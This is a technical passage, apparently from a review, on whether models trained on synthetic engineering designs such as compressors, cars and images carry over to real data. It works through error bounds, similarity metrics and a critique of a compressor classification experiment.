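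This holds even if the synthetic and real distributions are very close in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the example of the odd and even radii, changing each synthetic impeller's radius by one millimetre turns the synthetic set into the real one. Replacing millimetres with micrometres makes the distance a thousand times smaller without reducing the error.

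No engineer expects impellers to alternate between working and failing with every micrometre. Odunlami and colleagues make this expectation precise with a Lipschitz condition on the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by that of the other. A classifier predicts the first label when its log-odds are positive and the second when they are negative. Suppose that the model's log-odds f change by at most L_f per unit of distance and the true log-odds f* by at most L*. Around any synthetic design where the model gives the best label, neither can change sign within the radius

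r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L_f, |f*(x)| / L*)

The model therefore also gives the best label for every real design within that radius. For example, if the model's log-odds are 2 and change by at most 10 per unit of distance, while the true log-odds are 3 and change by at most 20, the radius is 0.15, the smaller of 2/10 and 3/20. The excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real design lies outside all such balls. If no real design lies outside them, the model does as well on real data as any classifier could, even when the two distributions don't overlap.

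This theorem is the most relevant one for engineering, since synthetic designs can be very close to real ones without matching them exactly. However, it is hard to use as a numerical guarantee, because the engineer doesn't know the true log-odds or how fast they change. The radius also shrinks to zero where the two labels are equally likely, and real designs close to a limit may fall there. The theorem also requires both labels to have some minimum probability at every point, which excludes a deterministic simulation that classifies each compressor as working or not.

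A second bound under Lipschitz conditions adds a multiple of the Wasserstein distance to the terms under the square root. A small distance therefore helps if the model and the label probabilities change gradually. Forcing the model to change more gradually reduces this multiple but makes it less able to fit the truth, so the bound may be lowest with a moderate constraint. Odunlami and colleagues recommend the bound based on balls in practice, because the proof of the Lipschitz bound involves very pessimistic steps.

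### Experiments with disks

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. The real points lay in a ring and the synthetic points filled a disk that contained the ring, so the density ratio had a maximum. They trained small neural networks on either real or synthetic points, with 100 random starts for each, and tested all of them on real points. The two groups of networks improved at a similar rate as the training sets grew. But with few samples, the networks trained on synthetic points varied much more, because by chance the ring might contain hardly any training points. They recommend using many more synthetic samples than one would use if the samples were real.

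In the next experiment, the group started the real and synthetic disks in the same place and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When it moved across the boundary between the two labels, one label disappeared from the training data and the error rose almost in a single step to the level of random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best networks still had the lowest possible error, while the worst had already reached that level. Moving the disk along the boundary instead kept both labels equally common, and the median error stayed well below chance even after the disks had separated completely, although results varied widely between runs.

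This comparison is useful for design data because distance alone would not have predicted its result. A synthetic set that is some distance from real designs can still work if it contains the same boundary between good and bad designs, while a closer set that consists almost entirely of failures may not.

The group also built a classifier that nearly reaches the worst case. With the disks fully separated along the boundary, the group trained it on synthetic data plus real points with inverted labels. Its error was within 0.17 percentage points of the best possible on synthetic points and within 0.16 percentage points of the worst possible on real ones.

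### Experiments with generated images

For a more realistic test, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The photographs showed four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, with 1,300 of each kind. A vision-language model described every photograph, and four image generators produced 32,200 new pictures from the descriptions. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 pictures because it needed so much computing.

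A neural network could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look real to people. This suggests that the two distributions barely overlap. If so, the guarantees based on the density ratio don't apply.

The group then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted ones. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs. Testing it only on generated images would not have revealed the failure on photographs. The result is also further evidence that the two distributions are mostly separate. If they overlapped, similar pictures would have conflicting labels, and no classifier could fit both.

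The group also trained 90 networks in the ordinary way, on generated images alone, using different architectures from 14 families. Among these, however, networks with lower error on generated images usually had lower error on photographs too. The relationship was strongly linear within each generator's images. It was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight-line fit to the synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variance in the real error (r² = 0.92).

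### Why both results can hold

The classifier with 99.25% error shows only that such a network exists. The group obtained it by training on photographs with the wrong labels, which a network can fit by detecting photographs and inverting its answer for them. Training only on generated images does not reward this behaviour, because the training set contains no photographs. The network learns features that separate cats from bears in generated images, and many of these features presumably occur in photographs too.

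The synthetic data therefore don't determine how a network behaves on photographs, but the network's architecture and training procedure make some behaviours far more likely than others. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the correlation to these inductive biases. They don't explain why typical networks do so much better than the worst case.

A high correlation also does not guarantee low real error. If every network's real error were twice its synthetic error plus ten percentage points, r² would be exactly 1. An engineer could then use synthetic error to choose between networks but would badly underestimate how often the chosen one fails. The 90 networks also ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to variants of modern image models, and a wide range of quality tends to raise r². The correlation might be weaker among a few good candidates, which are usually what an engineer has to choose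 between.

The images were also a favourable case because each generated picture had a real counterpart with similar content, and the full sets contained each animal in the same proportions as the photographs. Uniformly sampled designs have no such correspondence with real ones. A random set of compressors, most of which don't work, is more like the case of the disk that moved across the boundary, where networks trained in the ordinary way also failed.

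## How are realism and coverage measured, and do the measures predict performance?

The guarantees depend on quantities such as the density ratio, which an engineer can't observe. The engineer has only two finite sets of points, one real and one synthetic. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for comparing them, but nearly all can give badly misleading values in simple cases. A broad test on images examined whether such measures predict performance. The best single measure had a correlation of only 0.585 with results on real data, and a different measure ranked first when the test left out one group of datasets.

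To compare the formulas on a small example, suppose that each design has a single parameter. Four real designs have the values 0, 1, 2 and 10, and four synthetic designs have the values 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 20. Most people would call the synthetic designs at 0.5 and 1.5 realistic, the one at 20 unrealistic and the one at 5 doubtful. They would also notice that no synthetic design is close to the real design at 10.

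### Comparing whole distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over real designs:

D(real ‖ train) = E_real[log(p_real(x) / p_train(x))] = E_real[log w(x)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when real designs lie where training samples are rare. In the five-parameter cluster that holds a 0.00032 share of uniform samples, w is 3,125 for every real design, so the divergence is ln 3,125, or about 8.05. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite in this case, because most training samples lie where there are no real designs. The version above reflects coverage of real designs, and it becomes infinite if some of them lie outside the training support.

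The closely related Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, is the logarithm of the average of w² over the training distribution. The effective sample size of n training samples is therefore n × e^(−D₂). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never larger than D₂, so using it in the same formula can overestimate the effective sample size.

An engineer without the two densities can estimate the divergence from distances between designs. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, describe estimators that combine into

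D ≈ d × average of log(s / r) + log(M / (N − 1))

Here d is the number of parameters, N the number of real designs and M the number of synthetic ones. For each real design, s is the distance to its k-th nearest synthetic design and r the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. With k = 1, the example gives −0.35. A true divergence can't be negative, so four designs are evidently too few to estimate it reliably. More parameters make the problem worse, because d multiplies any error in the average.

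Wasserstein distance, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stays finite when the two sets don't overlap. For equal numbers of points on a line, sorting both sets and pairing them in order gives the shortest way to move one set onto the other. The example pairs 0 with 0.5, 1 with 1.5, 2 with 5 and 10 with 20, so the distance is (0.5 + 0.5 + 3 + 10) / 4 = 3.5. The last pair accounts for 71% of it.

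The Wasserstein distance depends on units, since an impeller radius in micrometres would outweigh every other feature of a compressor. Estimating it accurately also takes a lot of data, because even two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart, and with ten parameters, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many points. As the impellers with odd and even radii showed, a model can fail completely even when the distance is tiny, if performance changes abruptly between similar designs.

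Fréchet distance simplifies the calculation by treating each set as a normal distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

F² = |μ_r − μ_s|² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and synthetic, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter, F² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example, the means are 3.25 and 6.75 and the standard deviations are 3.96 and 7.83, so F² is about 27.2. Pairing the points exactly and averaging the squared distances gives 27.4, so using only the means and standard deviations makes little difference here.

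Comparing only means and standard deviations can lose much more information when designs form clusters. If half of all real designs have the value −1 and half have 1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a Fréchet distance of zero from them, although it is densest at 0, where there are no real designs.

For images, researchers usually calculate the Fréchet distance on features from a neural network trained to recognise photographs. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* warns against using such a network on engineering shapes without checking that its features are meaningful for them. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that a network with random, untrained weights gave more sensible comparisons than a trained one for handwritten digits and pictures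 of sound spectra.

### Distances to the nearest design

An engineer can't tell from any of these numbers whether the synthetic designs are unrealistic or merely miss some real ones. Nearest-neighbour distances can separate the two problems. In the example, the average distance from a synthetic design to the nearest real one is 3.5, which reflects proximity. The average distance from a real design to the nearest synthetic one is 1.625, which reflects coverage. The second distance tends to fall as the engineer draws more samples, even from a poor generator, so comparisons are fair only between synthetic sets of the same size.

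Chamfer distance adds the two directions together, normally with squared distances:

C(A, B) = average over a in A of min |a − b|² + average over b in B of min |a − b|²

Each minimum is over the other set. The example gives 6.4 + 27.4 = 33.8, and again the sum alone doesn't show which direction made it large.

Engineers also use this formula to compare two individual shapes. Elrefaie and colleagues used it to measure the geometric diversity of their DrivAerNet cars, with A and B as sets of points on the surfaces of two cars. Because the formula averages over all the points, small parts have little effect on the result. If 1% of the surface moves by 5 centimetres, the Chamfer distance changes about as much as if the whole surface moved by half a centimetre. A wing mirror could easily be that 1%. Shape distance has in fact proved a weak predictor of how well models trained on cars transfer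 to other vehicles.

Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case:

H(A, B) = max(max over a in A of min |a − b|, max over b in B of min |a − b|)

In the example, H is 10, the distance from the synthetic design at 20 to the nearest real one. A single bad sample among a million could produce the same value, so an engineer can learn almost nothing about a typical sample from H. The one-sided version, the largest distance from any real design to its nearest synthetic one, is more useful. Here it is 5, so if performance changes by at most L per unit of distance, copying the label of the nearest synthetic sample gives an error of at most 5L.

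That guarantee is weak when L is large. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* shows two bicycle frames that would be nearest neighbours among thousands by most distance measures. One has a disconnected tube, and their deflections under the same load differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Variety within one dataset

Some measures can be computed without real designs. The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest convex region that contains every sample, and its volume measures how far the samples spread. On a line, the volume is the distance between the extremes, which is 19.5 for the synthetic points but would be 4.5 without the sample at 20. Adding samples between the extremes doesn't change it. The volume is also zero unless there are more samples than parameters, so the 14 real compressors, with 21 features each, have a hull volume of zero however different they are.

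Determinantal diversity starts from a table of similarities, for instance

S_ij = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2h²)

where the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The determinant of this table is the score. For two designs with similarity s it is 1 − s², so it is close to 1 for unrelated designs and 0.02 when s is 0.99. With h = 1, the synthetic points score 0.63 and the real ones 0.35, since three of the real ones are close together. Moving the sample at 20 out to 200 would leave the score practically unchanged, while the hull would become ten times as long. But a single duplicated design makes the determinant zero, no matter how varied the others are.

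The two measures can disagree. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* compares a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network on an artificial two-parameter problem. The adversarial network's designs had the larger hull, but the autoencoder's had the better determinantal score.

Similarity-based scores also depend on settings unrelated to the designs. *AeroZoo* (2026), a benchmark of aerodynamic flow problems, uses such a score to compare its own shapes with two car datasets. One of the ratios rises from 7 with 50 shapes to 36 with 400, and from 23 to 64 as the bandwidth increases. The ranking is more stable, with five of the benchmark's shape families scoring above both car datasets in 30 of 35 settings.

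Car shapes are harder to compare, because two computer models of cars may have no parameters in common. A signed distance function avoids this problem. The engineer places the same grid of points around every car and records the distance from each point to the nearest surface, with opposite signs inside and outside the car. Each car becomes a list of numbers of the same length, so the engineer can subtract one car's list from another's. A weighted average of several lists defines a new car, so a few baseline designs can produce a whole dataset.

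An engineer can then describe the dataset before simulating any cars or training a model. Its size is the number of samples, and its density is how closely they fill the range of possible blends. Its diversity is the average distance between pairs of baseline designs, divided by the length of the grid so that units don't matter. With a fixed number of samples, greater diversity means lower density, so a more diverse dataset may well produce a surrogate that is less accurate on that dataset's own test set. The blending weights also show how far a new car lies outside the training region. The engineer should scale this distance by the difference between the baseline designs, because moving from one saloon towards a similar one changes the shape much less than moving towards an estate.

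Because the measure averages over pairs, adding a design can lower it. Suppose two saloons are 1 unit apart and an estate is 4 units from each, so the average is 3. Adding a third saloon halfway between the first two lowers the average to 2.33, although no design has been removed. The average also measures only the variety of the baseline designs, so it would be just as high for three wildly unrealistic cars that were equally far apart.

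### Precision, recall, and the Density and Coverage scores

The most popular measures for generative models are precision and recall, which use the spacing of the data to decide what counts as close. Each real design is surrounded by a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic designs that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real designs that fall inside at least one ball around a synthetic design, where the radius is the distance to that design's k-th nearest synthetic neighbour.

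Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements, both of which use only the balls around real designs:

Density = (1 / kM) × Σ over synthetic designs of the number of real balls that contain the design

Coverage = the share of real balls that contain at least one synthetic design

With k = 1, the real designs at 0, 1 and 2 have balls of radius 1. The design at 10 has its nearest neighbour at 2, so its ball has radius 8 and extends from 2 to 18.

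| Synthetic design | Real balls that contain it | Distance to the nearest real design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

Three of the four synthetic designs are in at least one real ball, so precision is 0.75. The Density score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1.25. Every real ball contains a synthetic design, so the Coverage score is 1. Recall is also 1, but only because the synthetic design at 20 has a ball of radius 15, which reaches the real design at 10.

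The sample at 5 counts as realistic only because of the outlier, the real design at 10. The sample lies outside the three small balls but inside the outlier's large one. That ball also lets the sample count as covering the design at 10, even though they are 5 units apart. A real design is "covered" in this sense if some sample is at least as close to it as its k-th nearest real neighbour, which is a very weak requirement when real designs are few and scattered.

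The Density score was meant to reduce the influence of outliers, and it partly does, since the sample at 5 adds half as much to the score as the ones at 0.5 and 1.5. But the score has no upper limit. Naeem and colleagues prove that it averages exactly 1 when the two distributions are identical, so 1.25 looks better than a perfect match even though one sample in four is far from any real design.

For the Coverage score they derive the average value for identical distributions as

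1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)]

With four designs in each set and k = 1, this is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, so the example's score of 1 is again higher than a perfect generator would usually get. For large sets of equal size, the average approaches 1 − 1/2^k. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 designs in each set and k = 5, which gives 0.969, but few engineers have that many real designs. With 14 real compressors and a million synthetic ones, the number of synthetic designs alone could push the Coverage score close to 1.

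Large real datasets cause a different problem for the Density score. Fox and colleagues show that the score estimates the synthetic density divided by the real density, averaged over real designs. The real density cancels in this average, leaving the total synthetic probability in the region where real designs occur. If all synthetic designs fall within that region, the average is 1, even if their frequencies differ greatly from those of the real designs. Fox and colleagues conclude that the score becomes unreliable as the sets and k grow together, though it can still help compare generators at the same sample size.

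### A classifier that separates real from synthetic

The proxy A-distance is a rough estimate of the divergence in the error bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. It takes the error rate ε of a classifier that separates real from synthetic designs, measured on equal numbers of both kinds, and turns it into

A = 2(1 − 2ε)

This is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 2 for one that makes no mistakes.

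The value depends heavily on the classifier. In the example, the best single threshold gets three of the eight points wrong, so A is 0.5. A classifier flexible enough to memorise all eight points makes no errors on them, so A is 2. Testing on new designs prevents memorisation from inflating the result, but a flexible classifier can still pick up differences that hardly matter. For example, it could recognise real zeolite recipes by their round temperatures, even when every synthetic recipe is close to a real one. The measure also stops being informative once the classifier can separate real from synthetic data almost perfectly, as it could with the generated images that Odunlami and colleagues compared with photographs.

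Unlike a single score, a classifier's predicted probabilities can be used to estimate the ratio of real to synthetic density at each design. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic designs gives a design a 90% chance of being real, the estimated ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real designs estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Engineers most need these estimates where either real or synthetic designs are missing, but the estimates are least reliable there.

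### A critique and a repair

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested twelve measures of this family on artificial data where the right answer was known. The measures came in six pairs, including precision and recall, and Density and Coverage. Each measure failed many of the fourteen checks, and some of the failures are directly relevant to design data.

All twelve measures failed a check in which the real and synthetic sets were completely separate in one dimension and identical in many others. Most of them use straight-line distance, in which many small differences obscure one large one. A set of compressors with impossible blade angles but twenty other sensible features could therefore get a good score.

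Another check compared continuous numbers with the same numbers rounded to integers. All the measures failed this too, though mostly when the rounding was very fine. This is a concern for engineers because some parameters, such as the number of blades, take only whole values.

A third check used two cubes that overlap in 20% of their volume, so the correct score was 0.2, but no measure came close to it. To overlap by 20%, the cubes must share 85% of their length in each direction in ten dimensions, and 97.5% in 64 dimensions. The cubes are therefore almost in the same position, although 80% of each lies outside the other. Scores also changed with the number of real samples, in many cases even at around 10,000 samples.

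Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a synthetic dataset is good, although they may help to show which of two is better. They argue that failures on artificial distributions matter even though real data are much more complex, because a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of the same difficulties may occur together. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful if its users know which failures matter for them. That seems fair, and it makes the engineer responsible for checking which failures those are.

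Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to repair the Density and Coverage scores. Clipped Density makes three changes:

- No ball may have a radius larger than the median radius.
- No synthetic design may contribute more than 1.
- The result is divided by the score that the real designs get against each other, with a maximum of 1.

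In the example, the median radius is 1, so the ball around 10 shrinks to the range 9 to 11 and no longer contains the sample at 5. The samples at 0.5 and 1.5 each contribute 1 and the others contribute 0, which gives 2/4. The real designs at 0, 1 and 2 each lie in the ball around another real design (counting the edge as inside), but the one at 10 doesn't, which gives 3/4. Clipped Density is therefore 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

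Clipped Coverage counts the synthetic designs in the ball around each real design, divides by k and caps the result at 1. It then averages these values and converts the average to a scale on which replacing 10% of a perfect synthetic set with very bad samples lowers the score by 0.1. Because it doesn't shrink the balls, the sample at 5 still covers the design at 10, and the example's score stays at 1.

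Removing one point at a time shows how much each measure depends on it.

| Measure | All eight points | Without the real design at 10 | Without the synthetic design at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 3.5 | 5.75 | 1.83 |
| Hausdorff distance | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Density score | 1.25 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Coverage score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped Density | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
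| Clipped Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Limiting the radii can greatly change the Density score on real data. Salvy and colleagues examined 50,000 pictures from RESFLOW, an image generator trained on small photographs. Without the limit, the score was 2.47. The balls around four unusual photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a toy ship on a stand, each contained more than 10,000 generated pictures, while those around 48,373 of the 50,000 photographs contained none. With the limit, the score fell to 0.00.

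They also argue that a score of 0.4 on either new measure corresponds to a set with 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. In their test, both scores fell linearly as the share of pure-noise images mixed in with photographs rose. But "bad" here means as far from real data as noise is, so the best generators' scores of only about 0.4 on the small photographs don't mean that 60% of their pictures would be useless for training.

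The clipped scores don't fix every problem raised in *Position*. When Salvy and colleagues ran the paper's checks, Clipped Density met 19 of the 30 criteria, compared with 17 for the original Density score. Both Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage still failed the tests with the single separate dimension, the rounded numbers and the overlapping cubes. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the failures, including two in which Clipped Coverage scored 0.947 and 0.941 against a pass mark of 0.95.

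### Do the measures predict results on real data?

All these checks test whether a measure describes two sets of points correctly. An engineer choosing a training set needs to know whether a better score goes with a smaller error on real designs. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* makes one small comparison, on a two-parameter problem. The adversarial network's designs were closer to the original ones, with an average distance of 0.018 against 0.043 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder covered the original designs slightly better, at 0.090 against 0.100 (lower is better). When tested on the original designs, models trained on the adversarial network's designs scored 0.765, and those trained on the autoencoder's scored 0.675. The more realistic designs were also more useful for training, but this is a single pair of generators.

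Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, made a much larger comparison using images. They collected published results for 21 dataset variants from seven benchmark families, covering street scenes, aerial photographs, crops, industrial parts and medical images. The tasks were detecting objects, marking out regions of an image and estimating an object's position and orientation. For most variants, models were trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, but for the six street-scene variants it was the reverse.

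For each variant, the group compared real images with their synthetic counterparts or, where no counterpart existed, with the best match among ten randomly chosen synthetic images. They then averaged the similarities and correlated the averages with the published performance. Eight of the twelve measures concerned appearance, such as colour and texture. The other four concerned structure, and three of these counted the points that could be matched between two images in a geometrically consistent way.

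The best appearance measure was LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network and is designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. Its correlation with performance was 0.585, which accounts for about 34% of the variance in performance. The best structural measure, a point-matching method called LoFTR, reached 0.545. The comparison used 87,880 pairs of images, but each correlation was calculated from only 21 variants. Even if the variants were independent, a 95% confidence interval for LPIPS would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the data can't show that LPIPS predicts performance better than LoFTR.

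The ranking also depended on one family, DIMO, which contains four variants of a dataset of industrial metal objects. Without DIMO, LoFTR fell to 0.160 and the other two point-matching methods fell to about zero. SSIM, an older formula for structural similarity, then ranked highest at 0.338, while LPIPS dropped to 0.271.

Some of the correlation also comes from differences between tasks. Bartkowiak and colleagues pooled performance scores on different scales, so a measure can correlate well with performance by giving high values to the families with high scores. An engineer usually chooses between several synthetic datasets for the same task. When the group compared variants only within the same family, the correlation was 0.351 for LPIPS and 0.235 for LoFTR (on a logarithmic scale).

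### Combining appearance and structure

The group then tested whether the two kinds of measure are better together. Their combined score, SADGE, is

SADGE = aG + bA + cGA

where A is the similarity in appearance according to an image model called DINOv3, and G is the logarithm of one plus the average number of points matched by a method called MASt3R. Both are on a standardised scale. The last term allows similar structure to count for more when the appearance is also similar. The group chose the coefficients a, b and c to make the correlation with performance as high as possible.

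On all 21 variants, SADGE reached a correlation of 0.834, compared with 0.232 for DINOv3 alone and 0.531 for MASt3R alone. Combinations of two appearance measures reached at most 0.641, and combinations of two structural measures 0.558, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having three adjustable coefficients. But 0.834 is still optimistic, because the score was fitted to the same results used to evaluate it, and its formula was the best of sixteen that the group compared on these data. Within families, the correlation was 0.524.

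Held-out tests are more informative. Bartkowiak and colleagues fitted the coefficients on a random selection of variants and predicted the rest, repeating this 2,000 times for each selection size. The median correlation was 0.611 with three variants for fitting and 0.755 with ten. SADGE beat the best single measure in 55% of the draws with five variants and 73% with ten. These tests don't fully remove the optimistic bias, because the group kept DINOv3 and MASt3R fixed instead of choosing them again for each draw.

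The group also held out whole families, which is closest to the situation of an engineer with a new kind of data. The median correlation was 0.529 with two families for fitting and 0.841 with five. The second figure needs caution because it comes from only two remaining families at a time, and some pairs contain just three variants. Results varied about three times as widely as in the random draws. In 19% of the 112 splits, the correlation was negative, meaning that datasets with higher scores tended to give worse models.

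All of those failures involved DIMO. Its results follow structure closely, so including it in the fit can produce a score that relies mostly on point matching and works poorly elsewhere. The median correlation on new families was −0.04 when the fit gave almost no weight to the last term of the formula, and 0.81 otherwise.

SADGE therefore needs calibration on several varied datasets for which somebody has already trained models and tested them on real data. Image researchers can take such results from publications. Most engineering products have no comparable collections, and an engineer able to create one would already have direct evidence of which training sets work. Bartkowiak and colleagues themselves say that a final test of the trained model is still necessary.

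The audit also has limited relevance to design vectors. Its twelve measures included only one of those defined above, the Fréchet distance. Salvy and colleagues found that their scores correlated above 0.8 with people's difficulty in telling generated pictures from photographs on three of four image collections, but pictures that look real to people aren't necessarily useful for training.

There is also reason to expect weak predictions from any measure that uses only the designs, because it does not account for how abruptly performance changes near those designs or what the training procedure learns there.

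## What did an experiment on compressor designs find?

Picard and colleagues tested more directly whether realism matters by training the same kind of model on more and less realistic compressor designs and comparing the errors. Models trained on 70% random designs and 30% noisy copies of real ones did very well both on random designs and on designs close to real machines. But the copies in the test came from the same 14 compressors as the copies in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show that the mixture helps with a new compressor. Later work on bicycles, ships and wings doesn't answer that question either.

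### Twenty-two million compressors

Of the 21 features, 16 describe the compressor's geometry. The other five are operating conditions: the gas, its temperature and pressure at the inlet, and two Mach numbers, which give the speeds of the incoming gas and the impeller's tip as multiples of the speed of sound. Picard and colleagues took the 14 real geometries from six publications and chose ranges that cover them. They drew 19 million designs at random, sampling every feature except the inlet pressure uniformly within its range.

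Only about 8% of these designs worked. In the others, the simulation predicted that the gas would condense or that the flow would choke (reach the most the passage can carry) or surge (become unstable and even reverse). Picard and colleagues gave every failed design an efficiency of 0 and a pressure ratio of 1, so 92% of the random designs have the same two performance labels, a problem that more even sampling wouldn't have fixed. They warn that a model trained on such data to predict either quantity wouldn't perform well.

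Working designs were most common at low values of both Mach numbers. The group therefore drew another million designs with an inlet Mach number between 0.15 and 0.25 and a tip Mach number between 0.35 and 0.7, and 44% of them worked. This gave more than five times as many working designs for the same number of simulations. But the region covers only about 2.2% of the full range of Mach-number pairs, and these percentages imply that it contains about 12% of all working designs, so an engineer who sampled only there would miss the rest. Working designs may also be unrealistic, because they may combine dimensions that no manufacturer would choose.

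The last two million designs were the noisy copies of real compressors. The group plotted the geometries on two axes, each a weighted sum of the geometric features, to see where the different kinds lie. The real compressors formed clusters, most of them near the edge of the plot. Designs chosen for variety were sparse around these clusters, while the noisy copies left most of the plot empty. A plot like this can make designs look closer than they are, since two geometries at the same point may differ in the 14 dimensions the plot leaves out.

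### Three training sets and three test sets

The task was to predict whether a compressor works. Picard and colleagues used AutoGluon, which trains several kinds of machine-learning model and combines their predictions. They compared three kinds of training set: random designs only, 70% random designs and 30% noisy copies, and noisy copies only. They tested each kind at 100,000 and 1,000,000 samples, and trained ten models on separate random draws for each combination of kind and size.

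| Test set | Size | Source of the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 150,000 | The random samples |
| Real | 40,000 | The noisy copies of the 14 real compressors |
| Specialised | About 40,000 | The 14 real compressors, simulated under many operating conditions, keeping only points near the boundary between working and failing |

The group removed the test samples from the training data and made half of each test set working designs. They scored the models with F1, which combines two kinds of mistake:

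F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of working designs that the classifier accepts, FP the number of failing designs that it accepts and FN the number of working designs that it rejects. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. *Fast and Accurate Zero-Training Classification for Tabular Engineering Data* (2024) uses F1 because plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. For instance, a classifier that rejected every random compressor would have an accuracy of 92% but an F1 of 0.

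F1 also depends on the share of working designs in the test set. Consider a classifier that accepts 90% of working designs and 10% of failing ones. On a test set that is half working designs, its F1 is 0.9. If only 8% of the designs work, as in the random samples, its F1 falls to 0.59, and most of the designs it accepts will fail. Scores on the three balanced test sets are therefore comparable with each other, but an engineer can't use them to judge how the classifier would do on random candidates.

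### What the models scored

When trained only on random data, the classifiers had low and very variable scores with fewer than 10,000 samples. With 10,000 or more, most had an F1 above 0.6, which is still low, since accepting every design in a balanced test gives 0.67. With a million samples, the models did very well on the uniform test and varied little. They always did worse on the specialised test, where their scores were not very good even with a million samples.

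The mixture did very well on both the uniform and the real test. Its scores differed only slightly from those of models trained entirely on the matching kind of data, plausibly because removing 30% of the designs from a large random sample does little harm. It also slightly improved the results on the specialised test. Models trained only on noisy copies did worse on the uniform test with a million copies than with fewer, which Picard and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They plot these scores without printing the values, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

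The ten repeated models also capture only part of the uncertainty. Differences between their scores show how much the score depends on which samples are in the training set, but not how much it depends on the choice of compressors, because all ten models rely on the same 14. The pool of noisy copies contained 1.37 million designs, so any two training sets of a million copies shared about 73% of their designs.

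### Copies of the same machines

A model trained on noisy copies has already seen versions of every compressor in the "real" test set. A mixture of a million designs includes about 21,000 copies of each of the 14 machines. With noise of 1% of the range, two copies of the same compressor typically differ by about 1.4% of the range in any one feature, compared with about 41% for two uniform random designs. A good score on the real test therefore shows that the model can interpolate between near-duplicates. That is useful to a manufacturer adjusting an existing product, but it is little evidence that the model would work for a machine with a different combination of dimensions.

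The specialised test has the same weakness. Its operating conditions may be new to the model, but its geometries are those of the 14 compressors the group used to make the copies. Picard and colleagues say they expected the mixture to help on this test because both derive from real designs.

The random designs include no deliberate copies of any real machine, so for models trained only on them, the real and specialised tests do measure how well synthetic training carries over to real compressors. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the problem, but it favours the proposed remedy.

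Even for the random models, the low specialised scores have at least two possible causes. The designs are real, and they are close to the boundary between working and failing, where any classifier makes more mistakes. Simulating random geometries near their own boundaries and testing the models on them would separate the two effects. If the models did just as badly there, the boundary would explain the low scores, rather than the realism of the training data.

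The mix of labels may matter too, because about 10% of the designs in the combined random pool work, compared with half in each test set. Suppose a classifier trained on this pool gives a design a 30% chance of working and rejects it. In a balanced test, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 80%. This matters most near the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. If the noisy copies include a larger share of working designs, which seems likely, they could improve the score just by making the classifier reject fewer designs. Replacing the copies with working designs from elsewhere in the space would test this.

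The same simulator produced every label in this experiment, so only the inputs differ in distribution between the training data and the real designs. The experiment also tests only sparse coverage, because the sampling ranges include all 14 real compressors. A real compressor outside those ranges could lead to errors that none of the three tests would detect.

### Holding out whole compressors

A fairer test would leave one compressor out of the training data. The engineer would make noisy copies of the other 13, mix them with random designs, train the model on the mix and test it on the compressor left out. Repeating this for all 14 would give 14 scores, each for a compressor that was not used in training.

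These scores would be informative if compared with those of two other models. If the model did nearly as well as one trained with copies of the missing compressor, copies of some real machines would evidently help with others. If it did no better than one trained only on random designs, the benefit found by Picard and colleagues would be limited to machines already in the data. It could even do worse than that, because the copies replace random designs that might have been closer to the missing compressor.

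Leaving out all compressors from one publication at a time would be better still, because the fourteen machines come from six publications and compressors designed by one group may be similar. Schiffmann is an author of two of the six publications, and a third is a doctoral thesis from the same university.

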